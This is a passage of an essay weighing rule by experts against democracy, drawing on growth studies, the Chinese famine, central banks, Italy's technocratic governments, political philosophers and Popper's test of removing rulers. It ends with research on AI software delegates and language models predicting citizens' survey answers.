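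Narita's estimate seems too large. China and the United States are three standard deviations apart in their level of democracy, so it implies that politics accounts for 6.6 points of the difference in their annual growth, which is nearly all of it. That leaves almost no role for the advantage poor countries have in copying technology from rich ones. Settler death rates may also affect modern growth through factors other than politics, such as disease or education. Still, the result holds after controlling for countries' initial income and when using statistical methods that allow for some flawed instruments, so it deserves more attention than a simple correlation. Narita also finds that democracy raised excess deaths between 2020 and 2022, but that period ends just as China abandoned zero-COVID and its largest wave of infections began.

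### Good and bad autocracies

Average growth rates don't show how risky an economy is. In *Playing the long game*, the political scientist Carl Henrik Knutsen uses more than 200 years of data and reports that democracies grow more steadily and avoid the economic disasters that often strike autocracies.

*The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) examines which autocracies do badly by comparing personalist regimes, where one ruler or a small clique holds power, with institutionalised ones, where a party or other organisation constrains the leader. From 1961 to 2010, economic growth averaged 2.4 percent a year in democracies, 2.31 percent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37 percent in personalist ones. An extra percentage point of growth a year for fifty years makes a country 64 percent richer than it would otherwise have been. Growth rates varied more in both kinds of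 autocracy than in democracies.

After adjusting for other differences between countries, they found no clear difference in growth between institutionalised autocracies and democracies. They count Singapore under the PAP and China after Mao as institutionalised autocracies. This is the best cross-country evidence for Khanna's side, because it suggests that a well-organised ruling party can do about as well as an elected government, though not better. However, Doucette's simulations imply that such data could easily miss a real difference. The growth penalty for personal rule is also uncertain, since it appears clearly with only two of the six measures they tried.

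An institutionalised autocracy may not stay institutionalised. Blattman and colleagues write that Xi Jinping has systematically removed checks on his power. A country that abolished elections to copy the China of 2005 could end up governed more like the China of today.

Keeping weak elections may also be risky. *The Political U* (Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio, 2026) finds that hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and autocratic features, have incomes about 20 percent lower than either democracies or autocracies. The study covers about 170 countries from 1960 to 2024, and the gap was not just a temporary effect of changing systems. Polity, one of the indexes the study uses, has long scored Singapore near the middle of its scale, so by that measure Singapore is a striking exception among hybrid regimes.

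These studies compare elected governments with unelected ones, and most unelected governments aren't run by experts. A few researchers have looked at leaders' education instead. Timothy Besley, José Montalvo and Marta Reynal-Querol studied more than 1,000 national leaders and found that growth tended to suffer when a highly educated leader left office for reasons such as natural death. Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu later used more data and several other tests, including audits of Brazilian mayors, and found that leaders with degrees did no better than those without.

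### Checking growth from space

Most of this research depends on governments' own growth figures. Satellite images of lights at night offer a partial check, because richer places use more light and governments can't alter the images. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared reported growth with changes in night light in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. The same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. He estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35 percent, so true growth of 2 percent would be reported as 2.7 percent.

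The exaggeration compounds over time. If an economy grows by 2 percent a year for 21 years, it expands by 52 percent, but if the government reports growth of 2.7 percent a year, it appears to have expanded by 75 percent.

The gap remained after Martinez allowed for many differences between countries, which makes it less likely that autocracies just use light differently, perhaps because they have more heavy industry. The gap was also larger where governments had stronger reasons to exaggerate. In an interview, *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, he says the inflated figures are concentrated in public investment and government consumption, which outsiders can't easily check. Trade figures looked accurate, since the trading partner keeps its own records.

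Even if China exaggerated its growth by the average amount, a reported 9 percent would become about 6.7 percent, which is still very fast. Exaggeration also doesn't explain Narita's result, because he got a similar one using light instead of GDP. But false figures do make autocracies look better than they are in most other comparisons.

### Famine

People can die when a government acts on false figures. The Indian economist Amartya Sen argued that no substantial famine has ever happened in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Famines usually threaten a small part of the population, and a government can prevent one fairly cheaply by paying hungry people to do public work. Sen's argument depends on both a free press, which reports the hunger early, and elections, which let voters remove ministers who ignore it.

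China had neither in the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise rapidly. In 1958 the party moved peasants into huge communes and demanded record harvests, which local officials competed to report. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, nearly twice the 200 million it later admitted. Leaders believed that China had a surplus, so they cut the area planted with grain and took more grain from the villages.

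According to official statistics published later, the 1957 harvest was about 195 million tonnes and the state took 48 million, which left 147 million in the countryside. In 1959 the harvest was 170 million tonnes and the state took 67 million, which left 103 million. The harvest had fallen by 13 percent, but the grain left in the villages had fallen by 30 percent. The state sold some grain back, though not nearly enough. Estimates of the number of deaths vary widely, but many are around 30 million.

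Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found that death rates in 1959 and 1960 were higher in regions that grew more food per person. The state had based its demands for food on earlier harvests and couldn't adjust them quickly when the crops failed. In the summer of 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in a letter to Mao. Mao dismissed him and began purging people who agreed with Peng, so other officials learned to keep sending good news.

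China's one-child policy is a better example of expert error than Mao's rule, because Mao valued political loyalty above expertise and drove many trained people out of their jobs. Song Jian, a missile scientist who specialised in control theory (the engineering of feedback systems), projected that China's population could pass four billion by 2080. According to the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, his calculations helped persuade leaders to adopt the policy in 1980. Births per woman had already halved during the 1970s, before the policy began. In 1983 alone, officials sterilised about 20 million people, many by force. China's population is now shrinking, and the government pays parents to have children.

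Sen's claim has exceptions. Sudan had an elected government and a fairly free press in 1988, when famine killed perhaps 250,000 people in the south. Most of the dead belonged to communities on the other side of a civil war, and the government had little reason to want their votes. Malawi had an elected government in 2002, when hunger killed at least several hundred people after officials sold almost all of the country's grain reserve. Foreign advisers had recommended selling part of it.

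Democracy also does less about hunger that never becomes news. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze calculated in the 1980s that nearly 4 million fewer people would die in India each year if its ordinary death rate were as low as China's. By that count, India had as many extra deaths every eight years as China had in the famine. Elections seem to protect people from sudden catastrophes much better than from chronic poverty.

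### Central banks

Experts with real power have their best record inside democracies, and central banks are the usual example. A politician who controls interest rates will be tempted to cut them before an election to create a boom. As the 1970s showed, this tends to leave a country with inflation and no lasting gain in jobs. A central banker who has a long term and whom ministers can't dismiss has less reason to do this.

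In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 percent in West Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and between 7 and 9 percent in Italy, Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent. Countries with more independent central banks didn't have noticeably slower growth or higher unemployment.

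A comparison of sixteen countries can't prove that central bank independence caused the difference in inflation. The economist Adam Posen argued that in some countries, banks, pensioners and voters who hate inflation both protect the central bank and demand low inflation. Turkey offers newer evidence. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors in less than two years and insisted on low interest rates, and inflation passed 80 percent in 2022.

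Independent experts still make large mistakes. The US Federal Reserve expected the inflation of 2021 to fade by itself and kept its interest rate near zero until March 2022, when inflation was already about 8 percent.

### When to delegate

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy should give power to officials whom politicians can't easily control. He thinks it should do so only if

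- the legislature can state a clear goal and monitor progress towards it;
- the public's preferences about that goal are fairly settled;
- politicians would struggle to keep their promises if they held the power themselves;
- the agency has tools that are likely to work;
- the agency won't have to make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses.

Controlling inflation roughly meets these conditions. Nearly everyone prefers stable prices, politicians face a known temptation to let inflation rise, and interest rates do affect inflation. Immigration policy clearly doesn't meet them, because people disagree about the goal. Flood defence partly meets them. A legislature could tell an agency to protect a region against the worst flood expected in a century, as long as it also decided which districts to protect first.

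Tucker worries that central banks themselves have gone beyond these limits. Since 2008 they have bought trillions of dollars of bonds, which tends to raise the price of assets that richer people own. He wants legislatures to decide in advance what a central bank may do in an emergency and when it must come back to them.

Even a well-defined task can involve hard choices. Under Paul Volcker, the Federal Reserve raised short-term interest rates to nearly 20 percent in 1981. Inflation fell from 13.5 percent in 1980 to 3.2 percent in 1983, but unemployment reached 10.8 percent. Builders who couldn't sell houses mailed planks of wood to the Fed in protest. Economists could estimate how many jobs would be lost, but they had no special knowledge of whether lower inflation was worth those losses. Congress could have changed the law governing the Fed if it had decided it wasn't.

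Most government decisions can't be judged against a single number, as inflation policy can. In Britain, the elected government sets an inflation target of 2 percent, statisticians publish the rate every month, and the governor of the Bank of England has to write a public letter explaining any miss of more than one percentage point. There is no comparable measure for deciding whether the next billion pounds should go to hospitals, pensions or railways. An official who has kept inflation at 2 percent for ten years has shown great skill at controlling inflation, but not at making that kind of spending decision.

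Legislatures also tend to delegate tasks they expect experts to do well, so independent agencies have a good record partly because they get easier jobs. Judging autocracy by Singapore involves the same selection problem.

### Economists in charge of Italy

Since 2011, Italy has twice asked an economist to run the government. In November 2011, investors were demanding over five percentage points more interest to lend to Italy than to Germany. Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi resigned, and the president appointed Mario Monti, an economist and former European commissioner. Monti formed a cabinet with no party politicians, and parliament approved it, by 556 votes to 61 in the lower house.

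Monti raised taxes and quickly passed a pension reform that earlier governments had avoided. His labour minister, Elsa Fornero, was a leading expert on pensions. The reform raised the retirement age so suddenly that people who had already agreed to leave their jobs were left with neither a wage nor a pension. The ministry first put their number at 65,000, but the national pensions agency later estimated about 390,000.

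Italy's borrowing costs fell, but Monti can't take all the credit. The gap with Germany was still about five percentage points in July 2012, when Mario Draghi, then head of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro, and it narrowed a great deal afterwards. Italy's economy shrank by about 3 percent in 2012. An elected government might have done worse, but this is hard to judge because parties usually call in experts when things are already going badly. When Monti stood for election in February 2013, his coalition won about 10 percent of the vote. The Five Star Movement, a new party that campaigned against the political establishment, won 25 percent.

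Draghi became prime minister in February 2021, with a cabinet of eight independent experts and fifteen politicians and support from nearly every large party. His government ran a successful vaccination campaign and began spending about €190 billion of European recovery money. The economy grew very fast in 2021, though it was rebounding from the pandemic. In July 2022 three of the parties withheld their support in a confidence vote, and he resigned. That September, Brothers of Italy, the one large party that had stayed out of his coalition, won 26 percent of the vote, up from 4 percent in 2018. Its leader, Giorgia Meloni, replaced him.

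## Who has the right to decide, and who can remove those who decide?

Monti and Draghi could govern Italy only while its parliament supported them. A government of experts that replaced elections would face no such limit. Even if it made better decisions than elected politicians, that might not give it the right to decide, and people would still need a way to remove it if it turned bad.

### Being right and being the boss

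Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, divides the case for rule by experts into three claims: some political decisions are better than others, a few people know better than the rest which decisions are better, and this knowledge gives them authority over everybody else. He accepts the first two claims and rejects the third. By authority he means the moral power to create a duty by giving an order. A government without it may be able to enforce its orders with police, but those orders don't oblige anyone to obey.

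In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund asks Caplan, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls it the expert/boss fallacy to infer authority from knowledge. A surgeon knows far more than her patient, but she is allowed to operate mainly because the patient agreed to it. Most people never agreed to their government, so rulers need a justification other than consent, and being right isn't enough.

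His best example is religion. If knowing the truth gave people the right to rule, the followers of the true religion could rightly govern everyone who doubted it. Most believers would reject that principle, even though they think their own religion is true. Iran's 1979 constitution comes close to that principle by giving supreme authority to a senior Islamic jurist.

Estlund proposes a different test, that nobody may rule others without a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. He excludes some views, such as the belief that one race should rule another, but a mistaken view can still qualify. Claims about who the experts are will rarely pass this test. Khanna denies that Obama's economic appointees were true technocrats, and if he can reasonably reject Bernanke, other people can reasonably reject Khanna's choices.

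In 1861 the English philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people extra votes. Estlund accepts that a population governs itself better if it is well educated, but he denies that its educated members would necessarily govern better than the whole population, because they may share biases that do more harm than their education does good.

A government could try to correct for this by choosing a group of graduates with the same mix of races, classes and sexes as the country. If a doubter then pointed to religion, the government could correct for that too. But the doubter might still suspect that the group had too many people with some prejudice that is hard to measure, or a bias nobody has thought of yet. Estlund thinks even this last suspicion is reasonable, given how privileged groups have ruled in the past, and under his test one reasonable objection is enough to block the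 scheme.

Almost nothing could pass such a strict test, and plenty of sensible people doubt that ordinary voters should have power either. Estlund replies that equal voting is the starting point and only departures from it need a special justification. *Epistocratic Paternalism* (Estlund 2019), a later draft paper, calls this starting point "symmetrical subjection", in which nobody has a legal power over another person that the other doesn't also have over them. This is a reasonable answer, but someone who doesn't already care about equal power has little reason to start there. *Democratic Authority* also never specifies exactly which views count as qualified, and it assumes without argument that people can reasonably reject claims to superior political wisdom.

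Estlund does care about results. If fairness were all that mattered, he says, a country could settle every question by tossing a coin, which gives everyone equal influence because nobody has any. People prefer voting partly because they expect it to produce better decisions than a coin toss. In the 2019 paper he also asks whether a big enough gap in competence could justify rule by the wise, much as it lets parents overrule a small child. The person overruled would also have to be bad at making the decision, since a brilliant investor may not take over a sensible neighbour's savings. He doesn't conclude that voters are that bad, but he thinks defenders of democracy have to answer the argument.

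### Equality that people can see

The American philosopher Thomas Christiano has a different objection to rule by experts. His *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011) starts from the principle that a just society advances everyone's interests equally. But people disagree about what that requires, and their judgments tend to favour the kinds of lives they know. So nobody can confirm that the government treats them as an equal just by looking at its policies. Christiano thinks people have a basic interest in being able to see that it does, and that an equal say in making the law is a form of equal treatment everyone can see. He calls this public equality.

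A ministry might spend $70 million on flood defences in the north of a country and $30 million in the south because its engineers say the northern rivers are more dangerous. The engineers may be right, or they may have paid more attention to the region where most of them grew up, and a southern shopkeeper can't easily tell which. If she has the same vote and the same freedom to complain as a northerner, she may not know whether the split is fair, but she knows that the rules for deciding it didn't rank her below anybody.

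The same principle limits what a majority may do. Christiano also requires freedom of conscience, expression and association, and a minimum income. A parliament that took the vote away from a minority would destroy the equality that gave it authority, and a court could rightly overrule it. He supports giving courts this power only where they reliably strike down such laws and leave other laws alone, and he isn't sure American courts do.

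In *On Christiano's The Constitution of Equality*, Estlund (2009) doubts that unequal votes must express unequal concern. A country that gave graduates a second vote could sincerely say that it valued everyone's interests equally and merely trusted graduates' judgment more.

Jason Brennan makes a similar point more bluntly in *Judgments of Superiority* (Brennan, 2016). He imagines a shopper choking in a department store. A doctor offers to help, but a bystander with no medical training demands a coin toss to decide which of them will do it, because they are equals. Brennan thinks the bystander should get over himself, and so should voters who feel insulted by a competence test. He also responds to the saying that justice must be seen to be done. He argues that people can see justice being done only if it is being done, so if experts governed more justly, voting would give people only the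 illusion of justice.

Brennan is right that hurt feelings are a poor reason to accept bad government. But the doctor in the store has a licence, everyone there agrees that the shopper should breathe, and they will all know within a minute whether the doctor succeeded. None of this is true of the flood money. Christiano also worries more about bias than about insults. Brennan replies that people mostly vote for what they think is good for the country, not for themselves. That helps against selfishness, but a well-meaning engineer from the north can still misjudge what southerners need. Brennan concedes that if people stubbornly distrusted rule by the competent, the resulting instability might be a reason to keep democracy.

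### Growth or leisure?

German workers average about 1,340 hours a year, and Americans about 1,800. They produce similar amounts in an hour, so much of the difference in their incomes comes from the difference in hours. If an hour's work produces $80, the extra 460 hours, or about eleven weeks of work, are worth about $37,000 a year. Economists can estimate how much income people give up by working less, and doctors can say what long hours do to the heart. But neither has special knowledge of whether the free time is worth the lost income.

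People can choose for themselves to some extent, but laws on holidays, overtime and retirement apply to everyone. Researchers do measure which arrangement makes people more satisfied with their lives, but a government would still have to decide how much satisfaction matters compared with, say, having enough tax revenue to pay for hospitals.

Estlund believes that such questions can have right answers, and that some people judge them better than others. But even if values aren't just a matter of taste, technocracy faces the difficulty that nobody knows how to identify the people with the best values. An exam can test whether a candidate understands inflation, but a candidate with terrible aims could pass it. In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, Arneson (2019) is willing in principle to give power to whoever would use it best, but he admits that we have no idea how to construct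 a neutral test of moral competence.

In *Technocracy will Not Save Us, but More Democracy Might*, Pirsoul and Smith think scientists' authority during Covid should have ended with factual questions, such as how the virus spread and what a lockdown would do to infections. How much freedom or income to give up for fewer infections depended on values. They accept that governments sometimes can't wait for an election, since a delay of a week or two could lead to many deaths. That is a good reason to let officials act first in an emergency, but someone else can still review their decision a month later.

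### Power for those who use it well

The American philosopher Richard Arneson judges forms of government entirely by their results. In *Democracy is not intrinsically just* (Arneson, 2004), he says that people have a right to political power only to the extent that their having it leads to the best consequences. In his view, being born a citizen no more entitles someone to a vote than being born a duke entitles someone to rule.

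In his 2019 article, Arneson imagines a boat full of refugees sinking near a crowded beach. Everyone on the beach has a duty to help, but only a few people with lifeguard training can organise a rescue that saves all the refugees. Arneson thinks the sunbathers have a duty to obey the lifeguards, because otherwise people will drown. By the same reasoning, if a country could avoid disaster only under an undemocratic government, which he calls a "big if", its citizens would have a duty to support that government.

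Unlike government, the rescue ends in an hour, and everybody knows what a good outcome would be. Arneson's argument is still serious, because people who insist on an equal say usually expect others to bear some of the bad consequences. If elections led to worse wars and poorer schools, children and foreigners would suffer without having voted for either. He also points out that equal votes don't guarantee equal treatment. In Northern Ireland in the mid-twentieth century, a stable Protestant majority could use elected institutions to keep Catholics in an inferior position.

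But Arneson doesn't think experts have a right to rule either. They might pass better laws and still leave the country worse off, perhaps because people who no longer voted became less willing to cooperate for the common good. In that case, Arneson would not give them power. He and Estlund agree that some people know more about politics than others, and that knowing more does not by itself give anyone authority.

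Arneson, Estlund and Christiano disagree about whether good results would be enough to justify expert rule. If a council of experts would make everybody's life better, counting every side effect and with no risk of corruption, Arneson would put it in charge. Estlund would do so only if every reasonable person could also accept that all this was true. Christiano would object that the council's subjects had lost an equal say in the laws they lived under, however good those laws were.

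Brennan's position has elements of both sides. He treats competent government as a right, but his 2016 work relies more on comparing results. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, he concedes that the right is "often and perhaps almost always unenforceable". He points out that people can have rights that nobody enforces, but this leaves a large gap in a case for expert rule, because citizens need a way to remove incompetent rulers.

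### Getting rid of bad rulers

The philosopher Karl Popper asked how to arrange a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without violence. He thought Plato had been wrong to start by asking who should rule, because the natural answer is the best or the wisest, and then it seems perverse to limit their power. Popper called governments that people can remove peacefully democracies, and all others dictatorships.

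The case for elections as a peaceful way to remove bad leaders doesn't depend on voters being wise or having a right to an equal say. Berkovski, in *Bureaucrats rule the world, not leaders*, accepts that elections can't pick a wise leader and defends them only on this ground. Someone who cares only about results still has to take the argument seriously, because a system's results include what happens after it goes wrong.

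Here is a simple comparison with invented numbers. Elected politicians normally do good worth 10 points a year, and unelected experts do good worth 12. A bad government of either kind does harm worth 20 points a year, and each system gets two bad governments in a century. Voters remove theirs after four years, but the bad experts last for 15. The totals are

elected politicians: (92 × 10) − (8 × 20) = 760

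unelected experts: (70 × 12) − (30 × 20) = 240.

Even if the experts had only one bad government in the century, they would score 720. With two, they would come out ahead only if somebody removed each one within about seven years. Different numbers could favour the experts, but anyone who judges governments by results has to count how long the bad ones last.

Popper's test also affects the choice between kinds of democracy. In *The open society and its enemies revisited* (Popper, 1988), he argued for a two-party system. Under proportional representation, a party that loses a tenth of its votes can stay in office by finding a new coalition partner, whereas in a two-party system a similar loss usually removes it. Khanna prefers several parties because he thinks they hold one another to account. They may well do so between elections, but Popper argued that they can make it harder for voters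 to remove anyone from office.

The political scientist Adam Przeworski made an even more minimal case for elections in a 1999 essay. He argued that they are worth having because they let rivals take turns in office without killing each other, whether or not they produce good policies or represent anybody well. Suppose that two equally strong parties compete for office over five terms, and that holding office is worth 10 points a term. The party that loses the first election gets nothing that term but has an even chance of winning each of the next four, so waiting is worth 20 points on average. If it fights instead, it has an even chance of holding office for all five terms, which is worth 25 points on average, minus the harm it suffers in the war. It will accept defeat as long as that harm would be greater than 5 points.

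If the winner abolishes elections, the loser gains nothing by waiting. Only the prospect of more than 25 points of harm would then deter the loser from war. Przeworski adds that each side learns from an election roughly how many supporters the other could bring onto the streets, which makes a hopeless rebellion less tempting.

By Adam Przeworski's count, power changed hands through elections 544 times and through coups 577 times from 1788 to 2008, so elections are far from a guarantee of peace. They seem to keep the peace much better in rich countries. In 1997, he and Fernando Limongi reported that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. A technocrat could argue that wealth keeps the peace rather than elections, but the finding also fits Przeworski's argument, because rich countries have more to lose from a war.

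### When autocracies remove failing leaders

Leaders can be removed without elections. In *Making Autocracy Work*, the economists Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu study how some autocracies do this. Every autocrat depends on a small group, such as senior party members or generals, to stay in office. Political scientists call this group the selectorate. Besley and Kudamatsu argue that the selectorate will remove a failing leader if its members expect to keep their own positions afterwards, but will protect him, however badly he governs, if they expect to lose their positions with him.

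In a comparison of successful and unsuccessful spells of autocracy, leaders changed more often in the successful ones. When leaders died of natural causes, the ruling groups in successful autocracies seemed able to choose a successor without losing power.

This is the best answer to Popper that a defender of technocracy has, because it shows that a ruling party can discipline its own leaders. It is less clear that the discipline caused the success. A party may feel secure enough to change its leader after fast growth but not dare to in a crisis. The necessary kind of selectorate is also hard to create on purpose or to keep. After the famine in China, Mao remained chairman of the Communist Party until he died in 1976, partly because officials had seen what happened to Peng Dehuai.

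A selectorate can also remove a leader for reasons that have little to do with the public. In 1964 senior Soviet officials peacefully dismissed Nikita Khrushchev. His policies had gone badly, but he had also kept reorganising the party and threatening its officials' jobs. They replaced him with Leonid Brezhnev, who gave them the job security they wanted. Brezhnev stayed in power for 18 years, until his death, while economic growth slowed.

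In a technocracy, the selectorate would be whoever appoints the experts. Studies of Chinese officials show that superiors who appoint others can discipline their subordinates fairly well when they want to. But nobody outside the selectorate can remove it, whereas an election can at least replace the ruling party as well as its leader.

### Courts, term limits and emigration

Defenders of expert rule could try to replace elections with other checks, most obviously courts. A judge can dismiss an official who takes bribes, because the law defines bribery. But most bad government is legal, and no court could have removed Monti's labour minister for misjudging how many people her pension reform would leave without an income.

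Courts also need others to obey their rulings. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. Members of parliament got past soldiers to vote it down within hours, and later impeached him. The Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, but it could rule only because an elected parliament had brought the case. Judges would be in a much weaker position if a ruling council appointed them and could dismiss them.

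Term limits are simpler, since they don't require anyone to decide whether a leader has failed. Mexico had a single ruling party for most of the twentieth century, and from 1934 its presidents left office after six years and never came back. This prevented a lifelong dictatorship, but each president usually chose the next one, and the party stayed in power until it lost the election of 2000. Term limits also remove good leaders as quickly as bad ones, and rulers can repeal them. China's constitution allowed a president only two terms until 2018, when its legislature abolished the limit by 2,958 votes to two.

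Emigration lets people escape a bad government one at a time. Max Weber studied farm labourers who were leaving the great estates of eastern Prussia. As Berkovski recounts, they were materially more secure than other labourers in Germany. But they didn't want their children to spend their lives serving a master on someone else's land. This is weak evidence against Khanna's claim that people mainly want governments to deliver. It also shows that emigrants can give up a lot to choose who has power over them.

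But emigration doesn't remove the rulers. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out that it can even help them, because the people most likely to protest are often the first to go. Between 1949 and 1961 about 2.7 million people left East Germany. The government responded by building the Berlin Wall and stayed in power for another 28 years. Emigration also works badly for people who are old or poor, or whose skills no other country wants, and a government may find them easiest to neglect.

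Berkovski would rely mostly on officials checking each other, because a leader knows only what officials tell him. His own example shows how this can fail. In January 1917 the German navy wanted its submarines to sink merchant ships without warning, expecting to starve Britain into surrender. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg used trade figures and diplomatic reports to argue that Britain would adapt and America would enter the war. The High Command sided with the navy, and the Kaiser gave in to what looked like the greater expertise. The chancellor was right on both points, but nobody could remove the Kaiser for ignoring his advice until Germany had lost the war.

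### Would guardians prevent tyranny?

When The Cipher Brief asked Khanna how he would stop a technocratic elite from becoming a corrupt oligarchy, he answered that democracy doesn't prevent tyranny either, and that many Americans already feared it was producing a tyrant. He cited Plato's warning that democracy ends in tyranny unless "guardians" moderate it, and said that technocrats are the modern guardians. He said they would not be leaders for life and might be elected, but that some mechanism had to stop anyone from hijacking the country's long-term interests.

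Elected leaders such as Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Vladimir Putin in Russia have used their power to make themselves very hard to vote out. Project Syndicate's *Democracy without Democrats* raises the same problem for Popper's definition of democracy, which gives no guidance on what to do if voters replace leaders who believe in democracy with leaders who don't.

Germany in the early 1930s, the usual example, doesn't support Khanna's remedy. Its constitution had a kind of guardian, a president with wide emergency powers. From 1930 President Paul von Hindenburg used them to let chancellors govern by decree. The first, Heinrich Brüning, an expert on public finance, cut spending and raised taxes as unemployment soared. The Nazis never won a majority in a free election. They took 37 percent of the vote in July 1932 and 33 percent in November. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 because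 Hindenburg appointed him, after advisers assured the president that they could control Hitler.

Guardians with the power to stop a tyrant can also use it against a reformer. Thailand's Constitutional Court has removed five prime ministers since 2008, one of them for being paid to host a television cooking show. In 2024 it dissolved the party that had won the most seats in the 2023 election, because the party wanted to soften the law against insulting the monarchy. The judges could say they were protecting the country's long-term interests, and voters couldn't overrule them.

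Voters sometimes stop a government that is gathering too much power, without any need for guardians. Poland's Law and Justice party filled the constitutional court with its allies and turned public television into its mouthpiece. It lost its majority in the October 2023 election, when turnout was 74 percent, and left office.

If Khanna's guardians win and lose their positions in elections, voters remain the final check, and he is proposing something like the courts, upper houses and central banks that most democracies already have. If they don't, someone else would have to remove a guardian who became a tyrant, and Khanna doesn't say who in his answer to The Cipher Brief.

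### What technocrats and populists share

The political scientists Christopher Bickerton and Carlo Invernizzi Accetti argue that technocracy has a lot in common with populism, even though technocracy's supporters often present it as the cure. Populist leaders claim to speak for the real people against a corrupt elite and to know the people's will, while technocrats claim to know the correct policy. In their view, both imply that there is one right answer and that anyone who opposes it must be corrupt or ignorant, which leaves no good reason to have competing parties.

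In a party democracy, by contrast, decisions are legitimate because of the procedures that produce them, according to Bickerton and Accetti, whom Laniuk quotes in support of his own view. Losing an election doesn't prove that a party was wrong, so it can stay as it is and try again.

Italy's Five Star Movement combined both styles. It attacked the political class and let its members make decisions through an online platform, believing that honest, well-informed citizens would find sensible solutions that were neither left nor right. In February 2021 it asked members whether to support Draghi's government, and about 59 percent of the roughly 74,500 who voted said yes. The question mentioned a new environment ministry and the protection of the movement's achievements, which probably encouraged members to vote yes.

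Bickerton and Accetti's comparison fits some technocrats better than others. An economist who publishes her forecast and admits it may be wrong has little in common with a populist. The comparison does fit Khanna when he says that data captures people's wishes better than their representatives do, because he is then claiming to know both the people's will and the right policy.

The political scientist Sheri Berman argued in 2017 that technocracy helps cause populism. When governments hand more decisions to central banks, courts and the European Union, voters can change the party in power without changing the policy. Some of them conclude that the ordinary parties are all the same and turn to one that promises to overthrow the system. Elites then grow more afraid of voters and move more decisions out of their reach, which fuels more populism.

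The Italian elections of 2013 and 2022 fit this account, since protest parties did very well in both, each time after an economist had led the government. But both governments took office during a crisis, and a crisis can anger voters whoever is in power. Switzerland fits Berman's account less well. Its voters can overrule parliament several times a year, yet the right-wing populist Swiss People's Party has been the largest party since 2003. Immigration and cultural change seem to produce populist parties even where citizens have plenty of control. Technocracy probably makes populism worse in some countries, but there is little evidence that it is the main cause.

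### What people say about expert rule

Expert rule is fairly popular. In 2017 the Pew Research Center asked people in 38 countries about a system in which "experts, not elected officials" decide what is best for the country. In the median country, 49 percent called it a good way to govern and 46 percent a bad one. When Pew asked again in 24 countries in 2023, the median share calling it good was 58 percent. The two lists of countries differ, but support grew in most of those surveyed both times, perhaps because of the pandemic.

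| System | Median calling it good, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Representative democracy | 77% |
| Direct democracy | 70% |
| Rule by experts | 58% |
| A strong leader without checks | 26% |
| Military rule | 15% |

Many people must have approved of contradictory systems. In a country where 77 percent favoured representative democracy and 58 percent favoured rule by experts, at least 35 percent would have called both good. Some of them may want elected governments to listen to experts more or give them jobs such as running a central bank. Others may just be fed up with elected officials. In the same survey, a median of 74 percent said those officials don't care what people like them think.

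That is a serious complaint about elected politicians, and technocrats who promise to consult the public constantly are trying to answer it. But the people who like the idea of expert rule haven't necessarily agreed to give up elections, since Pew asked whether experts should make decisions but didn't ask who should be able to dismiss them.

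## Can AI and online consultation stand in for voting?

Most people in Pew's surveys think elected officials don't care about their opinions, so looking for other ways to be heard is natural. Software might help by predicting what each citizen wants, making decisions itself, or helping citizens find out where they agree. In each case, someone still has to decide whether the government must act on the result.

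### A software delegate for every citizen

In a 2018 talk, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed automating politicians by giving each citizen a software delegate that predicts how she would vote on a bill. Modern states make too many decisions for citizens to vote on all of them. The US House of Representatives took more than 700 recorded votes in 2023. Under Hidalgo's plan, a citizen could train her delegate on her reading habits, her social media posts or her answers to a questionnaire, and choose whether it votes automatically or asks her first. In its most ambitious form, the plan would create a senate with as many senators as citizens.

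Giving each voter a software delegate would be a kind of direct democracy rather than technocracy, because everyone would keep an equal vote and could overrule their delegate. It would also deal with Downs's problem of rational ignorance, since software can read a long bill with almost no effort from the voter. A law could make the delegates' votes binding on the government.

A government could also use the same predictions without giving anyone a vote. Officials could run the software on everybody's data to estimate what the public wants without asking anyone, then choose whether to follow the result. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise such simulations for replacing real participation with an algorithm's prediction of what citizens would say.

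Hidalgo later tested the idea with Jairo Gudiño and Umberto Grandi, using Brazilians' opinions on policies from the two main candidates' programmes in the 2022 presidential election. Language models trained on some of each person's choices predicted the rest of their choices better than a rule that assumed people always back their own side's proposals. In an early version of the study, the models predicted 69 to 76 percent of choices correctly. They were more accurate for liberal and college-educated participants than for others.

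### How well do models predict people's answers?

In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues had 1,052 Americans interviewed for about two hours each, then gave a language model each transcript and asked it to answer a long social survey as that person. The model matched about 69 percent of people's answers. That is better than it sounds, because people who retook the survey two weeks later repeated only about 81 percent of their own answers.

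A match rate can still overstate how well a model predicts people's answers. If 85 percent of people answer yes to a question, a model that always answers yes will match 85 percent of them without identifying anyone who says no.

In a harder test in 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues used Americans' answers to hundreds of questions to build a "digital twin" of each person. They then put new questions to both the people and their twins in 19 studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged only about 0.2, so the twins accounted for roughly 4 percent of the differences between people. The twins were more accurate for people who were richer, better educated or politically moderate. Adding detailed personal data did little to improve estimates of the public's average answer.

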